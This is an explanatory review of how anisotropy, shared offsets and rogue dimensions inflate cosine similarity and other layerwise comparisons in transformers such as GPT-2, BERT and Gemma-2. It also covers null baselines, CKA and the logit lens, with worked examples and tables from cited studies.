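# Anisotropy and baseline artifacts in layerwise similarity analyses of transformers

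## What do researchers compare when they compare a transformer's layers?

A transformer is the neural network behind almost all current large language models. It turns a text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and passes them through a stack of layers, a dozen in a small model and close to a hundred in a large one. The last vector determines the model's prediction of the next word. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, want to know what the layers in between contribute. They mostly either measure how similar two intermediate vectors are or convert one into words with the model's own output step. Both procedures return a result for any input, including unrelated vectors, so part of a score can come from the general geometry of the model's vectors or from the measure itself rather than from the relation under study. Recognizing that part,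 called an artifact, takes some knowledge of what a transformer computes and how the measures behave.

### From tokens to predictions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these studies, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For every token in the input, the model looks up a vector called the token's embedding, which is an ordered list of $d$ numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2, 1,600 in the largest). Each layer then changes the numbers but keeps $d$ the same. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, so a 12-layer model produces 1,200 hidden states for a text of 100 tokens, plus 100 embeddings.

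A layer consists of two blocks, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out. The attention block brings in information from the current and earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received; neither replaces it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the whole layer as a single update:

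$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is everything the two blocks add. ($F_\ell$ also depends on the hidden states of earlier tokens, which this notation leaves out.) If $h_0$ is the embedding, repeated use of the formula gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + \dots + F_{\ell-1}(h_{\ell-1})$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A token's hidden states at two different layers share many terms of the sum, and those at adjacent layers differ by only one, which matters for any comparison between layers.

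After the last layer, $L$, the model normalizes the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{logits} = \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U$$

The result is one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Each logit is the dot product of the normalized hidden state and that token's column (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

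The normalization step has two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu(z)$ of a vector $z$'s coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(z)$, and then applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ to each coordinate: $\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta$. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. LayerNorm's subtraction is different from centering, a correction that researchers apply to their data by subtracting a layer's mean vector, averaged over many tokens. LayerNorm works on one vector at a time and subtracts the same number from every coordinate, so it generally doesn't remove an offset that all tokens share.

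### Cosine similarity

The usual score for comparing two vectors is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so a vector and the same vector multiplied by ten have a cosine similarity of 1.

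The vectors $a = (1, 2, 2)$ and $b = (2, 1, -2)$ have a dot product of $2 + 2 - 4 = 0$, so their cosine is 0. Adding the same large vector, $m = (20, 10, 0)$, to both gives $(21, 12, 2)$ and $(22, 11, -2)$. Their dot product is 590 and the product of their lengths is about 598.9, so their cosine is about 0.985. The difference between the two vectors is still $(-1, 1, 4)$. With an $m$ ten times as large, the cosine is about 0.9998.

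The general formula shows where the rise comes from:

$$\cos(a+m,\,b+m) = \frac{a\cdot b + m\cdot(a+b) + \|m\|^2}{\|a+m\|\,\|b+m\|}$$

As $m$ grows, $\|m\|^2$ dominates both the numerator and the denominator, so the cosine approaches 1. Subtracting $m$ still recovers the original cosine of 0, but without that step the relation between $a$ and $b$ affects only the second or third decimal place. Someone who sees 0.985 and doesn't know about $m$ would probably conclude that $a$ and $b$ carry nearly the same information.

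### Within a layer, between layers, and into words

Studies that describe transformers "layer by layer" make three different comparisons, and a shared offset affects them differently.

One is between different tokens at the same layer. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, wanted to know how much a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. His data contained "dog", for instance, in a sentence about a panda dog running on a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back. If a word occurs in $n$ contexts and has hidden states $h^{(1)}, \dots, h^{(n)}$ at layer $\ell$, its self-similarity there is the average cosine over all pairs of distinct occurrences:

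$$\mathrm{SelfSim}_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos\big(h^{(j)}, h^{(k)}\big)$$

A value of 1 means that context does not change the word's vector. Researchers who use this kind of analysis typically claim that upper layers hold more context-specific representations than lower ones. Ethayarajh made this claim for the transformers BERT and GPT-2 and for ELMo, an older recurrent network.

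Other studies hold the token fixed and vary the layer. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) gives the standard formula, $C_{d,s} = \mathbb{E}_t[\cos(z_d(t), z_s(t))]$, which is the cosine between token $t$'s hidden states at depths $d$ and $s$, averaged over tokens. Researchers commonly interpret high similarity as redundancy. For example, *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) treats a very high cosine between adjacent layers as a sign that the later one contributes little new information, and labels a group of layers with similarities above 95% "idle".

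There are two variants of this comparison. Some researchers compare what the layers add instead of the accumulated hidden states. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compute the cosine between the contributions $F_i$ and $F_j$ for the same token and average it over roughly 100,000 tokens. This is a separate quantity, because two hidden states with a cosine near 1 can contain layer contributions that point in any direction at all. Other researchers compare whole datasets. They run $n$ inputs through the model and stack the hidden states from one layer into a matrix with $n$ rows, as *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) does. A popular score for two such matrices is centered kernel alignment (CKA), whose linear form is

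$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the matrices after centering and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is high when inputs that lie close together at one layer also lie close together at the other. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of vectors leaves it unchanged. Cosine similarity doesn't have that freedom: if a layer merely rotated every hidden state, the cosine between layers would fall although the relations among the inputs stayed the same.

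The remaining kind of analysis involves no second hidden state. It decodes a single one into vocabulary, and its basic tool is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced. The idea follows from the update rule. Written in terms of an intermediate hidden state, the model's true output is

$$\mathrm{logits} = \mathrm{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L-1}F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]W_U$$

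and the logit lens sets the sum, meaning everything the remaining layers would add, to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

Hidden states from any layer can be multiplied by $W_U$ because they have the same dimension at every layer, as *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) notes. The normalization must stay because $W_U$ was trained on normalized vectors, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) states explicitly. $W_U$ was also trained on the last layer's hidden states, and the logit lens often returns nonsense for early layers.

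The output is usually a grid with one column per position in the text and one row per layer. Each cell contains the token with the highest logit, and its color often shows how high that logit is. In nostalgebraist's grid for a passage from the GPT-3 paper's abstract, the column after "We train GPT-3, an aut" contains "oreceptor" at some layers and later settles on the correct "oregressive". Researchers typically claim that the model has a fairly good guess at the next token somewhere in the middle layers and that later layers refine it. The top token alone is a crude summary, so nostalgebraist also plotted the rank of the model's final answer at each layer and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the final distribution, which is zero when two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. On multiple-choice questions, *The Hard Decision Layer* tracks only the logits of the answer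 letters. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses the lens to compute an accuracy score over prompts with a known one-token answer.

### What would unrelated vectors score?

None of these numbers means much without a null baseline, which is the score a measure gives when the relation being tested is absent. For cosine similarity, most people implicitly use zero. There is a good argument for zero, but it depends on an assumption.

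Suppose two vectors point in independent, uniformly random directions in $d$ dimensions. Their cosine depends only on the angle between them, so we can treat the first vector as the north pole, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) does. The cosine is then one coordinate of a random unit vector. Each value is as likely as its negative, so the mean is 0. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, which must be $1/d$. The cosine therefore has variance $1/d$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$.

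For $d = 768$, the standard deviation is about 0.036, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives from the full distribution that over 99.7% of random pairs fall within ±0.108. In three dimensions, every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so a cosine of 0.2 is unremarkable. In 768 dimensions, the same cosine is more than five standard deviations from the mean, so everyday spatial intuition is a poor guide.

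The assumption is that the vectors have no preferred direction. Independence alone isn't enough, as a theorem in *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) shows. Draw every coordinate of two vectors independently and uniformly between $s$ and $t$. As the dimension grows, their cosine approaches

$$\frac{3}{4}\left(1+\frac{st}{s^2+st+t^2}\right)$$

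This limit is the squared mean of a coordinate divided by its mean square. It is 0 for a range symmetric around zero, 0.75 for coordinates between 0 and 1 (¼ over ⅓), and about 0.96 for coordinates between 1 and 2, even though the two vectors are unrelated. The nonzero mean plays the same role as the vector $m$ in the three-dimensional example.

Hidden states are anisotropic, meaning that they spread unevenly over directions, so the similarity expected by chance has to be estimated from data. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word with a self-similarity of 0.95, which is the average cosine between its occurrences in different contexts. If random words have an average cosine of 0, this score means that context hardly affects the word, but if they average 0.99, it means that context affects the word strongly, because its occurrences are less alike than those of unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore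 sampled random words at each layer, computed their average cosine, and subtracted it from the raw score.

The choice of null also affects how significant a similarity appears. Patrawala and colleagues used two nulls for the cosine between adjacent layers' contributions in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Against random normal vectors, a cosine below −0.1 is at least six standard deviations from the mean. When they instead drew vectors independently from each layer's actual outputs, a typical case of the opposition they were studying was roughly three standard deviations from the mean. They also point out that both nulls assume the layers are independent, which they can't be, because each layer's input includes what the previous layer added.

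Shuffling provides a more general baseline. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline". They keep one matrix of hidden states fixed and permute the rows of the other, so that row 5 of $X$ no longer belongs to the same input as row 5 of $Y$. They recompute the score for many permutations, take a high quantile of the results as a threshold, and set any observed score below it to zero. Shuffling destroys the pairing but preserves everything else about the two sets of vectors, including their anisotropy. Some studies test a relation other than the pairing. The retrieval study with the ±0.108 range measures whether the shift from a human-written passage to its machine-written counterpart has a consistent direction, so its null keeps the pairs intact and flips the sign of each shift at random.

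For dataset-level scores, the null is often above zero even when the data have no preferred direction. Chance deviations in a cosine cancel on average because they can be positive or negative, but the numerator of CKA is a sum of squares, which can't cancel. Gröger and colleagues prove that for independent data with uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance, the expected squared size of the cross-covariance matrix is $d_x d_y/(n-1)$, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the two dimensions and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 768 dimensions on both sides and 1,000 inputs, linear CKA between two unrelated sets of random vectors is about 0.43. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives a similar calculation for the overlap between two randomly initialized attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block). The expected score is $128/897 \approx 0.143$, and a simulation gives the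 same value.

The null also depends on how researchers choose the number they report. If they search all pairs of layers in two models and report the best match, chance alone will make that maximum higher than a typical pair's score, and searching more layers raises it further. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the entire search on the shuffled data and compare the maximum from the real data with the maximum from the shuffled data.

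A vocabulary readout also needs a baseline, even though it doesn't use cosine similarity. Some token always has the highest logit, so the logit lens returns a token for any vector, including random noise. Ranks need a baseline too. A random ordering of GPT-2's vocabulary would place the correct token at about position 25,000 on average, but on ordinary text a fixed list of tokens sorted by frequency would easily do better. A rank of 500 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A fairer baseline is the rank the lens assigns to the same token when the hidden state comes from an unrelated passage.

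## Why do unrelated tokens look similar?

In most transformers, the average cosine between randomly chosen hidden states is well above 0, and it has become the usual measure of anisotropy:

$$A_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(h, h')\big]$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the hidden states of two randomly chosen tokens at layer $\ell$, usually from different texts. However, $A_\ell$ is sensitive to only one kind of uneven spread.

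Most later work starts from the values that Ethayarajh reported in 2019. He ran sentences from a set of semantic similarity tasks through 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2 and through the two-layer ELMo. He excluded words with fewer than five contexts and sampled 1,000 word occurrences uniformly at random. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between occurrences was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12. Upper layers were generally more anisotropic in BERT and ELMo too, although BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its characters and ignores the sentence, had an average near 0. Ethayarajh concluded that high anisotropy is inherent to putting words into context, or at least a by-product of it.

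### The size of the offset

A shared offset is enough to produce values like these. Write each hidden state at a layer as $x = m + z$, where $m$ is the layer's mean vector and $z$ is whatever distinguishes this token from the average. Then $z$ has mean zero by construction. Call its mean squared length $s^2$. For two independent tokens, every term that contains a lone $z$ averages out:

$$\mathbb{E}[x\cdot x'] = \|m\|^2 + m\cdot\mathbb{E}[z'] + \mathbb{E}[z]\cdot m + \mathbb{E}[z]\cdot\mathbb{E}[z'] = \|m\|^2$$

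$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 = \|m\|^2 + 2\,m\cdot\mathbb{E}[z] + \mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = \|m\|^2 + s^2$$

If the vectors don't differ too much in length, the average cosine is close to the ratio of the two:

$$A_\ell \approx \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+s^2} = \frac{1}{1+(s/\|m\|)^2}$$

The average cosine between unrelated tokens depends only on the size of the spread relative to the offset. It is 0.5 when the two are equal and falls to 0.1 when the spread is three times the offset.

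Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) report the values needed for this formula in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They took the 1,000 most frequent token types (vocabulary entries) in a corpus of web text and averaged each type's hidden states over all its occurrences to get one centroid per type and layer. They measured the length of the mean of all centroids and the average distance of a centroid from that mean. The last column below shows the formula's result for some of their layers in the smallest GPT-2 and in Gemma-2 2B, a 26-layer Google model.

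| Model | Layer | Length of offset | Mean distance from it | Ratio | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 | 4 | 47.8 | 38.3 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 67.0 | 53.7 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 99.1 | 67.9 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 | 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 | 0.10 |
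| Gemma-2 | 6 | 50.2 | 54.8 | 1.09 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2 | 12 | 96.2 | 64.7 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2 | 20 | 185.3 | 139.0 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2 | 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The GPT-2 rows have the same shape as Ethayarajh's curve, with a plateau near 0.6 and a late rise. Between layers 8 and 12, the centroids move apart as their average distance from the center roughly doubles, but the cosine still rises because the offset grows more than fivefold.

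The close match at 0.6 is probably partly luck, because the inputs aren't exactly the quantities in the formula. A centroid averages away the differences between occurrences of the same token, but $s^2$ should include them. If those differences contributed as much variance as the differences between types, the implied cosine at GPT-2's middle layers would be 0.44 instead of 0.61. The formula also calls for a root mean square distance, and a mean distance is never larger than that. Both substitutions raise the implied cosine. The weighting could change it in either direction, because the centroid figures count each type equally, while random tokens from a text are mostly common words. *Zipfian Whitening* puts the frequency of "the" at about a million times that of "isotropy", and because word vectors cluster by frequency, the mean over types differs from the mean over running text.

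### Which layers and which models?

In both models in the table, inflation is worse in later layers than in early ones, even though the model has done little to tell contexts apart in the early layers. Gemma-2 starts with hardly any inflation, reaches about 0.7 halfway up and stays near there, while GPT-2 is at its worst in the last layer. A raw cosine of 0.6 between two tokens would be unusually high at Gemma-2's input but slightly below average near its output.

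Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, repeated the random-pair measurement on four models, each with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. GPT-2 and XLNet were far more anisotropic than BERT and ELECTRA. Bihani and Rayz attribute the gap to reading direction, since they class GPT-2 and XLNet as models that learn from context on one side only, and BERT and ELECTRA as models that learn from both. This is weak evidence because there are only two models in each group and they also differ in training objective. ELECTRA's low score also has another explanation, discussed below. In their data, BERT's average rises at every layer, so they don't reproduce the drop that Ethayarajh saw at BERT's last layer.

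Some published curves peak in the middle of the network instead. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, compared encoders such as BERT, which read a whole text at once, with decoders such as GPT-2, Llama-2 and Falcon, which predict the next token from the earlier ones. Encoders had fairly flat profiles. All the decoders had bell-shaped ones, highest in the middle layers. But their score isn't the average cosine. They center the hidden states and compute

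$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the centered matrix. This is the share of the variance that lies along the single direction of greatest variation, and centering has already taken the offset out of it. The two scores can therefore rank the same model's layers differently. GPT-2 does this: its average cosine is highest at layer 12, while Bihani and Rayz found that its top ten directions hold up to 97% of the variance, most of it in one direction, especially in layers 3 to 8. (One or a few coordinates with extreme values can be behind such a direction.) A claim that GPT-2 is "most anisotropic" at some layer means little until one knows which score it refers to.

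Anisotropy can differ greatly between models, so a baseline measured on one model cannot be used for another. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the embedding spaces of six recent large models and finds about 60 times as much anisotropy in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic model.

### Rare tokens

The oldest explanation for transformers starts with rare words. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained a standard transformer to translate between English and German. They found that the cosine between almost any two of its word embeddings was positive, whereas embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method, were spread around the origin. The translation model used the same matrix for its input embeddings and its unembedding, a technique called weight tying, so the training signal at the output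 shaped the embeddings directly.

That signal has a simple form. Suppose the correct next word is $y$, the last hidden state is $h$, and the model gives word $k$ the probability $p_k$. One step of training with step size $\eta$ changes the vector $w_k$ of word $k$ by

$$\Delta w_k = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[k=y] - p_k\big)\,h$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for every other. The correct word moves toward $h$, and all the others move away from it. Even "is" accounts for only about 1% of the words in the translation data, so a typical word spends nearly all of training being wrong. A rare word is almost never pulled toward anything in particular. It only gets pushed away from the hidden states of other words, and since every rare word gets pushed away from the same hidden states, they all end up in the same region.

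Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for a word that never occurs. If some direction $v$ has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling as the word's vector moves along $v$, so the optimum lies at infinity. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region that contains them all) excludes the origin. They extend the argument to rare words in another theorem.

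Biś, Podkorytov and Liu extended this idea in 2021. According to *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024), they found that the embeddings within each of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa have drifted together in one direction, and look like a narrow cone only after projection to fewer dimensions. They called the cause the "common enemies effect" because words that are wrong in the same contexts move together.

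This account leaves two gaps in explaining why hidden states look similar. First, Gao and colleagues' theorem assumes that all hidden states lie on one side of the origin, which is close to assuming that they already share an offset. This assumption explains why the embeddings cluster, but the theorem doesn't explain why the assumption would hold. Second, the offset in GPT-2's hidden states doesn't come from its embeddings, at least for common tokens. Adler and colleagues measured an offset of length 2.4 at the input and 34.8 after the first layer, so the layers add nearly all of it.

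Token frequency does have other effects. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed token embeddings across training checkpoints and found that frequent tokens stay closer to their average position than rare ones. The correlation between log frequency and distance was about −0.5 in two families of decoders. In EuroBERT, an encoder trained on a balanced mix of languages, it was −0.2 for one size and +0.1 for another. They also argue that training amplifies a few directions in which the hidden states already vary. In their tests, directions extracted from the activations received more of the training gradient than control directions did, so anisotropy may partly reinforce itself.

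### Sharp attention

Rare tokens are probably not the only cause of anisotropy, because it also appears in models that have none. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested models that work with characters or bytes, whose vocabularies are so small that no token is truly rare. Every one of them had a clearly positive average cosine in at least one layer. Those that both read and predict characters or bytes, such as ByT5, tended to have higher averages than those that predict words or word pieces. Speech transformers, including Whisper and HuBERT, were anisotropic too, with an average of at least 0.2 in every layer of every model tested. Several image transformers were also anisotropic, but ViT had low values throughout and MiT was close to isotropic. Most convolutional networks, an older design for images that has no attention,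 were isotropic.

Godey and colleagues suspect that the attention block makes unrelated tokens look similar. For each token, attention takes the dot product of a query vector with the key vectors of the tokens it can read from, and a softmax turns the results into weights. The researchers fed random embeddings to one untrained BERT layer, after adding the same vector to all of them. As they lengthened this vector, the attention weights concentrated on fewer tokens. The layer's outputs also had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than its inputs at every length they tried, so even an untrained layer adds a little anisotropy, and a deep stack could compound it.

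One can see from the dot product why an offset sharpens attention. Split the query into its mean and a remainder, $q = \bar q + \tilde q$, and do the same for the key of token $j$:

$$q\cdot k_j = q\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot\tilde k_j + \tilde q\cdot\tilde k_j$$

The first term is the same for every $j$, and adding a constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. The second term grows with the mean query and differs between keys, so a large $\bar q$ can widen the gaps between the keys' scores.

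To find out whether this happens in practice, Godey and colleagues examined the saved checkpoints of one MultiBERT training run. The mean query and the mean key both drifted, in similar directions in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last ones, while the dot products grew and the attention became sharper. They interpret this as training pushing for sharp attention and producing anisotropy as a by-product. The alignment of the two means is weaker support than it looks, since by the equation above the product $\bar q\cdot\bar k$ cancels in the softmax. The untrained layer is evidence that an offset sharpens attention, but the claim that a need for sharp attention creates the offset rests on two trends that coincide in a single run of a text model.

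They also checked whether a longer mean vector goes with a higher average cosine across a model's layers. It did for most text models, but not for GPT-2, HuBERT, or one size of Whisper. The offset formula suggests why GPT-2 is an exception. The cosine depends on the ratio of spread to offset, so it need not rise as the offset gets longer. In Adler and colleagues' data, GPT-2's offset more than doubles between layers 1 and 9 while the ratio stays between 0.76 and 0.82, so a correlation with length over those layers would mostly pick up noise.

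### A family of isotropic transformers

Machina and Mercer (2024) argue the opposite in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. They found that the large models in Pythia, a family of decoders that the research group EleutherAI released with many training checkpoints, have isotropic embedding spaces. These are ordinary language models, with self-attention and a softmax over a vocabulary full of rare tokens, so neither of the proposed causes can be sufficient on its own. They also tracked isotropy and anisotropy over training and found that anisotropic models don't develop as the earlier theories predict.

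Machina and Mercer's explanation for Pythia is that the large models optimize the final LayerNorm for isotropy. This is possible because LayerNorm's learned gain can shrink coordinates with extreme values, and its learned bias can cancel an offset that all tokens share. If so, the hidden states just before the final LayerNorm may still have a large offset, and the final LayerNorm would not correct comparisons of Pythia's middle layers. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the centered anisotropy score of Pythia-2.8B's internal layers grew during training and then leveled off. This doesn't contradict Machina and Mercer, because it concerns different layers and a different score.

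The claim that anisotropy is inherent to all transformers is too strong, and Godey and colleagues' own isotropic image model is a counterexample. The evidence much better supports a common tendency whose strength depends on architecture and training in ways that nobody has fully worked out.

### Does mean cosine measure isotropy?

Part of the disagreement is about the yardstick. Write $\hat x = x/\|x\|$ for a vector scaled to length 1. The cosine of two vectors is $\hat x\cdot\hat x'$, and for independent draws the expectation of the product splits:

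$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(x,x')] = \mathbb{E}[\hat x]\cdot\mathbb{E}[\hat x'] = \big\|\mathbb{E}[\hat x]\big\|^2$$

Unlike the offset formula, this is exact: the average cosine equals the squared length of the mean direction. It is therefore 0 for any distribution whose directions cancel out, however unevenly they are spread.

Rudman and Eickhoff, in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, use a definition that avoids this. They call a distribution isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, which means that its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix. Their illustration is a line, a circle and a sphere in three-dimensional space. If all three are centered on the origin, all three have an average cosine of 0, but only the sphere is isotropic. IsoScore, which Rudman and other colleagues proposed in 2022, puts a number on this definition. In terms of the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$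 along the principal directions, it works out to

$$\mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{1}{d-1}\left(\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2} - 1\right)$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the effective number of directions in use. It is 1 for the line, 2 for the circle and 3 for the sphere, so their IsoScores are 0, ½ and 1.

The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Shifting the sphere far from the origin brings its average cosine close to 1, but its IsoScore remains 1 because a shift doesn't change the variance. This affects how to interpret a result by Biś and colleagues, cited by Godey and colleagues, that removing the average vector makes hidden states almost perfectly isotropic. If isotropy means an average cosine near 0, subtracting the mean produces it almost automatically, while leaving the covariance unchanged.

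It is also unclear whether a model should be isotropic. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that isotropy is incompatible with clustered representations, which are desirable if the vectors are to separate categories. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that, across 108 small variations on one model design, several geometric scores for the last layer largely agree with one another, but none reliably predicts task performance.

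The average over random pairs is still relevant as a null baseline for cosine scores, but it doesn't show how those scores are distributed. Bihani and Rayz attribute ELECTRA's low score to its hidden states forming dense, well-separated clusters. If four tight clusters of equal size lie at right angles to one another, a quarter of random pairs score close to 1 and the rest close to 0. The average cosine is 0.25, but no pair scores near that. A cosine of 0.95 would look far above the baseline, even though a quarter of random pairs score about that high, so a usable null has to include the whole distribution of random-pair scores.

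## How can a few dimensions decide a similarity score?

The offset formula uses only the length of a layer's mean vector. That vector can be long because all of its coordinates are somewhat away from zero or because a single coordinate is enormous, and the average cosine is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, one can split the cosine of two vectors $u$ and $v$ by coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

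The cosine similarity of two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate. Averaging a coordinate's term over many random pairs gives its contribution to the average cosine $A_\ell$, and these contributions add up to $A_\ell$.

Suppose that 767 coordinates of a hidden state vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the remaining one is always 40. In the offset formula, $\|m\|^2$ is then $40^2 = 1600$ and $s^2$ is 767, so the average cosine is about $1600/2367 \approx 0.68$. All of it comes from the coordinate that has the same value for every token. If an offset of the same length were spread evenly over all 768 coordinates, each would have a mean of about 1.44. The average cosine would still be about 0.68, but each coordinate would contribute only about 0.13% of it.

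### Large means and large variances

The constant coordinate raises every score but doesn't affect which pairs score highest. If the other 767 coordinates are normally distributed, nearly all pairs in the example score between 0.63 and 0.72, and the differences among those scores come entirely from those 767 coordinates. A reader who knows the baseline could still learn something from these differences.

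Now suppose the odd coordinate is 40 for half of the tokens and −40 for the rest. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1,600. The average cosine is 0, so the layer looks isotropic by that measure. However, almost every pair scores close to either 0.68 or −0.68, depending on whether the two signs match, and the other 767 coordinates barely affect the score. Subtracting the mean doesn't change this, because the mean is already 0.

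Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, introduced the term "rogue dimensions" for coordinates that dominate similarity scores in either of these ways. To test whether such a coordinate also determines which pairs look similar, they deleted it, recomputed the cosines, and correlated the new scores with the old ones. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in the original scores that the remaining coordinates can explain. It is below 0.001 in the example with alternating signs and about 0.69 in the one with the constant coordinate. The second value is below 1 because a constant makes up more of a short vector than of a long one, so differences in length also affect the original cosine. A moderate $r^2$ is therefore weak evidence that the deleted coordinate varies much.

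### Measurements in four models

Timkey and van Schijndel split an 85,000-token sample of English Wikipedia into 128-token inputs and ran them through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a BERT variant with a different training recipe) and XLNet. All four models have 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They drew 500,000 random token pairs and computed each coordinate's contribution to the average cosine at each layer. The table gives some of their results, with coordinates ranked by contribution. The last two columns show $r^2$ after deleting the top coordinate or the top three.

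| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share of top coordinate | Share of top three | $r^2$ without top one | $r^2$ without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 | 0.626 | 32% | 64% | 0.985 | 0.888 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 0.461 | 38% | 67% | 0.894 | 0.797 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT | 3 | 0.234 | 79% | 80% | 0.514 | 0.504 |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
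| RoBERTa | 1 | 0.442 | 85% | 94% | 0.509 | 0.264 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet | 2 | 0.050 | 4% | 9% | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| XLNet | 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 98% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine similarity is 0.981, and one coordinate accounts for 99.6% of it. The top coordinate accounts for only 3% of the average in Word2Vec and 10% in GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

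GPT-2's last layer has some rogue dimensions that inflate all similarity scores and others that decide their ranking. One coordinate supplies 76% of an average cosine of 0.885, but after it is deleted, the remaining coordinates still explain most of the variation in the original scores ($r^2 = 0.819$), so it mostly raises all scores together. Deleting the next two as well lowers $r^2$ to 0.232, although they supply only 21% of the average. A list of contributions to the average cosine identifies only the coordinates that inflate scores, which can differ from those that decide the ranking. In BERT's layer 11, a single coordinate both inflates the scores and decides their ranking, and the other 767 explain less than 5% of the variation in the original scores.

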